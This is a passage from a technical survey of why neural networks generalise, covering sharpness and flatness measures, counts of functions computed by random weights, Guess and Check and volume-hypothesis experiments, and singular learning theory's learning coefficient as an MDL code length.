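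Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found a similar pattern in diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by a slope, itself the product of two weights, and add up the results. With one suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute slopes, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute slope. The sum is a good guide to generalization when most of the true slopes are zero, while the maximum is better suited to problems in which all inputs matter, so no single sharpness measure can be right for all data. When the researchers trained 200 such networks on a problem with 90 per cent of the true slopes at zero, the two measures could rank the networks in opposite orders.

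A more general approach treats all rescaled copies of a network as one point and measures curvature in the resulting quotient space. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proved that flatness in this space limits how steeply the network's output changes with its input, on average over the training data. With further assumptions about the data, it also limits the error on new inputs. The result relates flatness to the smoothness of the function, which is different from program length. With the constants in the bound held fixed, a network that computes sin(1000x) cannot be very flat because the function is so steep, though a program for it is only a few characters long.

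One also has to choose how to measure distance in the quotient. In the two-weight example, the quotient has a single coordinate, the slope β. If distance is the difference between slopes, the curvature is 1 at every β, so all slopes are equally sharp. If distance is the difference between the logarithms of the slopes, the curvature is β², so a slope of 10 is a hundred times as sharp as a slope of 1. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, a 2026 paper, credits Kristiadi and colleagues with the general point that flatness is invariant once one states the metric and transforms it correctly. Invariance therefore does not determine which metric to use.

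### Adding up the equivalent settings

Another reply is to measure the total volume of all the settings that compute a function. Without a prior, this fails because the volume can be infinite. In the two-weight example, the settings with a slope close to 1 form a strip along the curve w1w2 = 1. The strip narrows as w1 grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues proved that in rectifier networks with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers lies in a low-loss region of infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

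A prior makes the total finite because it gives little probability to extreme settings. Suppose both weights have N(0,1) priors and we accept the same small error in the slope for every target. A slope of 10 then takes about 14.5 more bits to describe than a slope of 1. With a uniform prior over weights between −100 and 100, the difference is only 0.4 bits. Both priors give the slope 0.7318295 a shorter description than the slope 1, even though 1 has the shorter program. Adding up volume therefore gives equivalent settings the same description length, but that length still disagrees with program length.

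A prior also distinguishes individual settings of the weights. Under bits-back coding with an N(0,1) prior, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) need the same number of bits for precision, since one weight tolerates ten times as much noise and the other a tenth as much. But the sizes of the weights add 1.4 bits at (1, 1) and 72 bits at (10, 0.1). *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) relies on this balance in a PAC-Bayes bound, where rescaling that lowers sharpness often increases the size of the weights. Dinh and colleagues themselves note that KL divergence stays the same under a change of coordinates, provided the prior is transformed along with the weights.

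### Why the Hessian formula gives infinity

It is tempting to calculate the volume around a minimum from the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic, the region where it stays within T of its minimum is an ellipsoid, which extends √(2T/λ_i) in the direction of an eigenvalue λ_i. For n weights its volume is

V = V_n (2T)^(n/2) / √(det H)

where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and det H is the product of the eigenvalues. A single zero eigenvalue makes the product zero and the volume infinite.

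The infinity is spurious because zero curvature at a point does not mean that the loss stays flat forever. At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, the zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other equally. Moving to (1 + t, 1 − t) gives a slope of 1 − t² and a loss of t⁴/2. With T = 0.005, the ellipsoid has no limit in this direction, but the loss actually reaches T at t ≈ 0.32. (The infinite strip follows the curve w1w2 = 1, which the straight line soon leaves.)

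Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, roughly as a Gaussian prior would, makes the volume finite but dependent on the constant. Making the constant 100 times smaller adds about 3.3 bits to the log-volume for each zero eigenvalue. If one minimum has 1,000 more zero eigenvalues than another, this change alone shifts the comparison by about 3,300 bits.

The standard MDL approximation for large samples has a related problem. It adds (D/2) log(N/2π) to the description length for a model with D weights and N data points. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 6.5 bits per weight, even for weights that have no effect. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, instead count the directions that change the network's predictions to first order. The example has one such direction rather than two. Singular learning theory, used in the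 later measurements on the Pythia language models, also handles directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic.

### Sharpness and generalization in trained networks

Early studies, mostly on small image datasets, often found that flatter trained networks generalize better. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that lowers the worst loss near the current weights, also often improves accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on a wider range of models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper networks always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower test error.

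| Models | Number | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | little on ImageNet, negative on shifted versions |
| BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | at most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version |
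| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | as low as −0.68 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison included only networks with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalized better, but this relationship did not hold across different kinds of augmentation. Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. One reason, according to Miyagawa's theory, is that SGD remains stable at a minimum only if the minimum's flatness score (lower is flatter) is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. A high learning rate therefore rules out sharp minima whether or not they generalize well.

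The BERT result bears most directly on goals. The models differed only in their random seeds and did almost equally well on test data like their training data. On one part of HANS, a test set that exposes reliance on shortcuts such as word overlap, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Sharpness on the training data did not identify which models had learned the shortcuts.

There are also theoretical counterexamples. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flatness provably implies generalization in some settings with two-layer rectifier networks. In other settings, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, but algorithms that minimize sharpness can still find networks that generalize well. The success of SAM is therefore weak evidence that flatness itself is responsible for generalization.

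More recent results are still mixed. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) report that their measure correlates strongly and consistently with the gap between training and test loss for ResNets and vision transformers on small image datasets. The measure captures how unevenly curvature is spread over the directions in a layer, and rescaling layers does not change it. But they chose the version of the measure with the highest correlation in each case, which biases the reported correlations upward. The measure also ignores the overall amount of curvature, so multiplying every eigenvalue by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, although each weight would then need about 5 more bits of precision. So even a perfect correlation with this measure would not support the argument that flat minima generalize because they take fewer bits to describe.

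*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared networks trained with and without regularization (weight decay, data augmentation and SAM). The regularized networks were often sharper, even by measures that layer rescaling leaves unchanged, and they generalized better. Among the unregularized networks, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance. Confidence may partly explain why the unregularized networks were often flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that once a linear classifier gets every training example right, enlarging its weights drives both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. An unregularized network can become very confident in this way and look flat.

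The amount of training data matters too. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and estimated the size of the low-loss region around each by moving the weights in 500 random directions. Networks trained on 60 digits reached about 67 per cent test accuracy, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached about 98 per cent. Both fit the 60 digits, but the less accurate networks had much larger low-loss regions when the loss was measured on those digits. An MDL account can accommodate this, because 60,000 digits justify using more bits to describe the weights than 60 do. Fan and colleagues also found that, for a fixed dataset, SAM and smaller batches led to larger regions and better accuracy.

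Their experiment on arithmetic modulo 97 is harder to reconcile with the idea that flat means simple. It shows grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply, and the low-loss region shrank steadily. Fan and colleagues cite compression experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, which suggest that Kolmogorov complexity falls during grokking. The volume estimates are rough, since they cover only the part of the region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach, and the compression results come from separate experiments. If both results hold for the same network, it has a shorter program and a smaller basin after learning the rule than it had after memorizing the examples.

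## Networks with random weights and the functions they compute most often

Flatness and basin size describe only the weights near one trained network, so they leave out distant weights that compute the same function. A more direct way to find which functions fill the most weight space is to draw weights at random many times and count how often each function comes up. This works only for small problems, because on large ones almost no function would come up twice.

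### Counting Boolean functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the functions computed by a network with random weights. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectifier units and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a 128-bit truth table describes any function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew between 10^7 and 10^10 weight settings from several Gaussian and uniform distributions and recorded the function the network computed with each.

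Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function should account for about 1.1 per cent of draws and the thousandth for about 0.001 per cent. The formula implies that probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude across all 2^128 functions. Most of this range is extrapolation, since a function with a probability far below 10^−10 is unlikely to appear in ten billion draws. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

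Zipf's law implies that the frequencies are very unequal but does not identify the frequent functions, so Valle Pérez and colleagues scored the truth tables by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string consists largely of repeated blocks. In a sample of 10^8 weight settings, all the high-frequency functions had low scores. They found a similar relationship in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but for this network they had to approximate the probabilities and measured complexity as the share of images close to a decision boundary.

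### An upper bound and its exceptions

The theory behind the experiment predicts that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f. K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as a Lempel-Ziv score, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound comes from the half of the coding theorem that carries over to networks, that a function with a large share of weight space has a short description.

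There is no matching lower bound for individual functions, so a simple function can have a probability far below the upper bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that randomly drawn functions usually lie close to the bound, but this would happen even if many simple functions were very rare. Take a = 1 and b = 0, and suppose that at most 2^K functions have complexity K. Those at least 20 bits below the bound each have a probability of at most 2^(−K−20), so their total probability at each level of complexity is at most 2^−20. Over 128 levels, this adds up to about 1 in 8,000. A plot of sampled functions will therefore include hardly any of these exceptions, however many exist. Finding one requires choosing a simple function in advance and calculating its probability.

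Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is a good candidate. A program can compute it by reading the inputs in turn and flipping a single stored bit at every 1. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is also low, because its truth table begins 0110 1001 and each doubling of the table's length only requires copying two earlier blocks.

Changing any one input changes the parity, so a network that computes parity on seven inputs must give opposite outputs for all 448 pairs of input strings that differ in one place. Networks with random weights tend to give such neighbours the same output. In a very wide rectifier network with two hidden layers, no biases and inputs of −1 or 1, a given pair of neighbours receives opposite outputs only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a truth table made by coin flips. These figures do not give the exact probability of parity, but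 they suggest that parity is much rarer than its short program would lead one to expect.

Mingard's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a simplified, discrete network whose architectures correspond one-to-one with Boolean formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins AND-terms with ORs, as in "(A and B) or (not A and C)". The thesis shows that random weights in this network are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short DNFs, and that the network can learn these functions but not those that need long DNFs.

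Parity of seven inputs needs 64 DNF terms, the most that any function of seven inputs can need. Each term must mention all seven inputs, because a term that left one out would accept both odd and even cases. Parity has one of the shortest programs but one of the longest DNFs, and the discrete network's prior tracks DNF length rather than program length. The thesis therefore treats parity as a special case that generalises badly.

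The same gap could matter for goals. If two goals have programs of 100 and 120 bits, the bound limits the share of weight space that each can have, but the goal with the longer program may still have the larger share. The bound shows only that a goal with no short description cannot be common. This usually doesn't settle arguments over which goal an agent will learn, because the goals being compared usually both have short descriptions.

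### What a compression score misses

The experiments also use a narrower measure than program length. A short program can print the first 128 binary digits of π, but these digits have high Lempel-Ziv complexity because they contain almost no repeated structure that the algorithm can detect. If the function with this truth table is rare, it fits the prediction when complexity is measured by Lempel-Ziv, but under Kolmogorov complexity it would be another exception, a simple function that is rare.

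The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order in which the truth table lists the inputs. If a short program scrambles that order, the network and all the probabilities stay the same, and the table's Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a little more than the length of the program. But a table that was regular in the usual order may now score about as high as a random one.

True Kolmogorov complexity would not give a definite ranking either. Any 128-bit table has a program that contains it, so the complexities of all 2^128 functions lie within a range of about 128 bits, and changing the programming language can shift them by far more than that.

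Valle Pérez and colleagues tried other scores, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. All of them correlated with probability, but the scores conflicted for some functions, and the researchers did not settle which best captures the regularities of real data.

Some of the measured preference for simplicity may be a preference for nearly constant functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied entropy, which is low when almost all the entries in a function's truth table are the same. They proved that, in infinitely wide networks, the bias towards low entropy increases with the number of rectifier layers. A nearly constant function can have a short description, but so does the function that copies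 the seventh input to the output, which has the highest possible entropy because half its entries are 1. A network could therefore strongly prefer a nearly constant function to the copying function even if their shortest programs were equally long.

### Activation function, weight scale and depth

If simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. This is hard to test with rectifier networks, because their simplicity bias barely changes with the scale of the weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* therefore uses tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. As the standard deviation of their random weights increases, deep tanh networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

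The researchers drew 10^8 weight settings for networks with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and varied the standard deviation of the weights, σ, from 1 to 8. The bias resembled that of rectifier networks at σ = 1 and was weaker at σ = 8. They then trained σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. The σ = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ = 1 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Across 1,000 starting points, the function that the σ = 1 networks found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas the σ = 8 networks typically found functions more complex than the target.

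The σ = 8 networks still strongly favored simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to make simple functions common overall, because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity. If there are 2^K functions of complexity K and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely, which is roughly what the researchers found for the σ = 1 networks. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each one is far less likely.

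A further experiment separated the effect of the bias from that of the range of available functions. The researchers discarded every network whose function exceeded a maximum complexity and then raised the maximum. Once the maximum exceeded the target's complexity, the σ = 1 networks' error hardly changed, because they rarely used the additional functions. The error grew steadily with the maximum for a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data.

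The results on images are similar but less direct. Tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images generalised worse with larger weights and with more layers. On MNIST, larger weights also made complex functions more common among random networks. The full calculation cannot be repeated on datasets this large, and changing the weight scale also changes how training proceeds. The weaker bias towards simple functions is therefore a plausible cause of the extra errors, but there may be others.

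EleutherAI, a research group, looked for a related effect in the volume around individual networks. Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger weights and more layers can make random networks' functions more complex. If complex functions fill less space, the volume around such networks should be smaller. EleutherAI used the local volume measure introduced in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025). This measure gauges how far the weights can move in random directions before the outputs change too much. The group tried one to five additional layers, five activation functions and a tenfold range of weight scales, with 100 random networks for each setting.

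The expected decline in volume did not appear. Volume also predicted learning poorly when EleutherAI trained networks on modular addition. Networks using rectifiers had similar volumes to those using GELUs, a smooth variant of the rectifier, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

This result is consistent with the Boolean experiments, because a function can be common by occupying many separate regions of weight space, and local volume measures only one of them. Local volume also depends on output probabilities, which can change without changing any classification. But the result makes it risky to estimate a function's total share of weight space from the neighbourhood of a single network.

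### Does training find functions in proportion to their volume?

These results concern randomly drawn weights, but in practice networks are trained with methods such as SGD rather than by drawing weights until some fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues made an initial comparison of the two approaches using the seven-input network. For one target function, two variants of SGD reached individual functions about as often as expected from each function's share of the weights that fit the training data, with some scatter. Ordinary SGD did not reach zero training error on this task.

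Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, carried out a much larger comparison. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they labelled every item in a test set the same way. With 100 test items and two classes, for example, there are 2^100 possible functions. For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimiser, they typically trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks from different random weights. They stopped training each network when it first classified all the training data correctly, then counted how often each function appeared.

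They compared these counts with the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each function when one draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training data. They could not sample it directly for realistic networks, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process. The approximation is based on infinitely wide networks with random weights, whose outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution that can be calculated from the architecture.

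The two sets of probabilities agreed well for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar measurements. The estimated posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities, which had low error and low complexity. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias towards functions that generalise comes mainly from the architecture, and that the optimiser and batch size have smaller effects.

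If training does behave like this, the share of weight space that fits the training data gives a guarantee about new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound of the form

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where m is the number of training examples, P(U) is the probability that random weights label them all correctly, and ε is the average error of the networks that do. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and P(U) = e^−1000, the error is at most 9.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In their experiments with 10,000 images split into two classes, convolutional networks had an error of 2.3 per cent on MNIST, against a bound of 13.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 32.0 and 48.5 per cent. When the researchers randomised some of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose with the actual error.

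The agreement between training and volume may not extend to the networks of most interest. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide networks so that the Gaussian process would be accurate. According to Mingard's thesis, optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but the approximation breaks down as networks begin to learn features (internal representations suited to the data). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* suggests that the optimiser's biases probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. The functions that random weights compute may therefore be an unreliable guide to a language model's behaviour.

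### Guess and Check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran a more literal test, without a Gaussian process, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Their method, called Guess and Check, drew random weights for a network until one setting classified every training example correctly, then measured that network's accuracy on new data. They also proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good solutions fill much more of the low-loss weight space than bad ones.

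The method is feasible only for very small training sets. With two classes and 32 examples, random guessing would label every example correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The random networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD, even though a network like LeNet can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

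This last comparison depends on how one groups the networks. Once a rectifier network without biases classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any classification. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights before measuring the loss, and compared only networks with similar normalised losses. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses. Their result therefore concerns volume at a given loss and does not explain why SGD reaches lower losses than typical random solutions.

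Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with Chiang and colleagues' SGD runs, which started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights are unusually large and produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the classifications are correct. SGD then almost stops, often with the decision boundary still close to the training examples.

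Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks for each method. Guess and Check averaged 82.8 per cent test accuracy, and SGD with the original starting weights averaged 83.6 per cent. With the smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Using smaller weights made no difference to Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer does not change the classifications. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, and accuracy improved in almost every case. On this task, the solutions that SGD tends to find occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the data.

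Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under Guess and Check, and random weights fitted the data equally often at every width. This agrees with an earlier prediction by Valle Pérez and colleagues that a function's probability depends little on the number of weights once the network can express enough functions. Random weights fitted the data less often in deeper networks, which generalised worse under Guess and Check and the same or worse under SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture, at least when data are scarce.

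Two differences in method may partly explain why this result differs from the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found. First, Mingard and colleagues stopped training at the first perfect classification of the training set, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, which moves the decision boundary further from the examples. Second, in some of their experiments, Mingard and colleagues' Bayesian calculation required outputs close to −1 or 1, while Guess and Check accepts any output with the correct sign. The stricter requirement excludes many solutions with boundaries close to the examples, so how well volume predicts behaviour could depend on the tolerance.

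### Pakman and colleagues' account of the conflict

Other researchers had found support for the volume hypothesis with sampling methods from statistical physics. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Zhang studied a small network that separated points on two spirals. Typical networks with zero training error had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang extended this approach to more tasks in 2026. They often found that typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD.

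In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) propose that the amount of training data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with all ten classes. They used three convolutional networks: a base model with 75,958 weights, a slightly deeper one and one about twice as large. Every weight was either −1 or 1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of weight settings in it.

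There are far too many settings to count, and drawing them at random would almost never produce one that fits 600 labels. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with equal estimates for all combinations.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and measure the new accuracies.
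3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g/g′), where g is the current estimate for the old combination and g′ the estimate for the new one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the resulting combination by a factor greater than 1, which makes further visits to it less likely.
5. When the search has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

Common combinations need larger estimates to keep the search from returning to them, so the final estimates are proportional to the true counts. To save time, the researchers considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. Several searches ran in parallel on overlapping parts of this range and exchanged networks. The longest runs took 645 hours.

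Among the settings with no training errors, the counts at each test accuracy had a single peak and fell rapidly on either side. The test accuracy at the peak is therefore the one to expect from a random network that fits the data. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set or by SGD on small batches. The ranges below cover the three architectures.

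| Dataset | Training images | Random networks (%) | Gradient descent (%) | SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5–30.9 | 55.2–59.5 | 46.2–58.0 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6–70.5 | 78.8–84.1 | 77.0–83.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 72.9–77.1 | 85.5–89.0 | 80.0–87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7–33.4 | 53.6–61.2 | 49.9–59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 61.5–62.1 | 72.8–77.5 | 67.6–76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 65.6–68.1 | 71.0–79.6 | 72.4–79.8 |

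With 30 training images, gradient descent was 21 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the typical random network, but the difference fell to 5 to 14 points with 600. The peaks also became narrower as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, because the many solutions that fit the data then differ widely in quality. With more data, the architecture increasingly determines what a typical solution is like.

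The data only partly support this account. The gap shrank in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 images, but grew in four of them between 300 and 600. It was still substantial at 600, and nobody has tested whether it disappears with more images. The trend also depends on how the gap is measured. For the base model on MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of gradient descent grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

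Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights are another limitation. Gradient descent needs a special procedure to train such networks, and if that procedure works less well than ordinary training, the experiment understates the advantage of training. The number of images may also matter less than how far they narrow down the solution, which would vary from task to task. Wider networks improved random sampling here but not in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so the details of the architecture also have some effect.

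Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the data used to test it, so the claim that good solutions fill more space has no fixed meaning until one chooses a test. They regard simplicity bias as more fundamental, because the architecture and the distribution of the weights define each function's probability without reference to a test set. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, each generalises well by its own standard, so one would have to measure the space each fills to learn which fills more.

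Trained and randomly sampled networks may differ in kind even when their test accuracy is similar. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some sampled according to volume and others trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD. After both groups had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent test accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 per cent.

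## Compressing the Pythia language models and the learning coefficient

Drawing random weights until one setting works is infeasible for a large language model, so the counting experiments stop at small networks. Singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, offers a way to study volume in larger ones. It describes how fast the volume of weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold falls. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses SLT to derive an MDL code for neural networks. It then tests whether SLT's measure of complexity tracks how far one can compress Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights) from many stages of training.

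### Why networks are singular

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how quickly the predictions change as the parameters move, so the second condition means that a small step in any direction changes the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

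Neural networks fail both conditions. In the two-weight network w2 relu(w1 x), multiplying w1 by a positive number and dividing w2 by the same number leaves the function unchanged, and at (1, 1) there is a direction in which moving the weights leaves the slope unchanged to first order. Larger networks have many more such directions, and their number varies across weight space. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by half its number of parameters, which gives every solution in a given network the same score. But in a singular model such as a neural network, solutions with the same number of weights can differ in complexity.

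### How the volume of good weights shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that as ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. If m = 1, the volume simply scales as ε^λ, and specifying the region takes about λ log2(1/ε) bits. Halving the tolerance adds λ bits.

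Three loss functions of two weights show what λ measures. Each has its minimum at (0, 0), and the tolerance is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The last column gives the exact figure when both weights have a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | Bits, ignoring constants | Exact bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 20 | 20.3 |
| w1² | 1/2 | 10 | 10.0 |
| w1² w2⁴ | 1/4 | 5 | 4.0 |

The first loss is regular. Its good weights form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε. The second loss does not depend on w2, so its good weights form a strip that is narrow in only one direction. With the third loss, w1 can take any value as long as w2 is between −1/32 and 1/32, which already covers a 32nd of the square. All second derivatives of this loss are zero at the minimum, so the Hessian cannot be used to estimate the volume.

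The multiplicity m matters when several directions tie for the slowest shrinkage. The loss w1² w2² has λ = 1/2, like w1², but m = 2. Its low-loss region is a cross with two equal arms, and specifying it takes 7.0 bits instead of the 10 needed for w1².

For a network with d weights, λ is at most d/2, the value for a regular model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of λ for the region around one trained network, the local learning coefficient (LLC), and proves that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves it the same. Such a change can multiply volumes only by a bounded factor, which alters c but not the exponent. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against flatness therefore does not affect the LLC.

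The proof that λ is unaffected by a change of coordinates requires the change to be smoothly invertible. Storing the square root s of a weight w fails this requirement at zero. The loss w² becomes s⁴, and λ at zero falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Ignoring c also discards information, since the losses w² and 1,000,000 w² have the same λ but the second takes about ten more bits at any small tolerance. In the two-weight network, every positive slope has λ = 1/2, so λ cannot distinguish slopes with short programs from slopes with long ones.

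### Watanabe's free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters for learning because it appears in the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of how well the weights fit the data on average under the prior. Taken over the whole of weight space, this is the Bayesian code length that bits-back coding bounds from above. For n data points,

F = n L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

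Here L is the average loss per data point at the best weights, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is the length of the data when encoded with those weights, and the second is the length needed to locate them. With n data points, a setting whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum fits the whole dataset noticeably worse. The useful region therefore has a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The third term is a small reduction for ties. With a million data points, each unit of λ adds 13.8 nats and each extra unit of multiplicity subtracts 2.6. The remainder contains the constant c and everything else that does not grow with the data.

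The same formula holds for a region around one solution if λ is the LLC, so it shows which regions the posterior favours. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 nats higher than region B but an LLC lower by 50. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior favours A below about 55,000 data points and B above that. If the two regions fit the data equally well, as with goals that led to the same behaviour throughout training, the loss terms cancel and the posterior favours the region with the lower LLC. An LLC lower by 1 makes a region n times as probable, so the margin grows with the amount of data.

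The result is about Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that SGD also prefers a low LLC, but no theorem establishes it.

### A code with short words for large volumes

Urdshals and colleagues turned the volume law into a two-part MDL message. The sender and receiver share an architecture and proceed as follows:

1. They choose a tolerance ε and list a finite set of distributions, such that every distribution the network can produce is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
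2. They measure the share of weight space that comes within ε of each listed distribution, and give it a code word of length minus the logarithm of that share.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and sends the code word for a listed one close to it.
4. The sender transmits the data, encoded with that listed distribution.

The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. A smaller tolerance requires a finer list, which makes the code words longer without shortening the encoded data much, because n data points are too few to distinguish such similar distributions. If the tolerance is g times larger than the best one, encoding the data can take about g extra nats, while the code word gets shorter only in proportion to log g.

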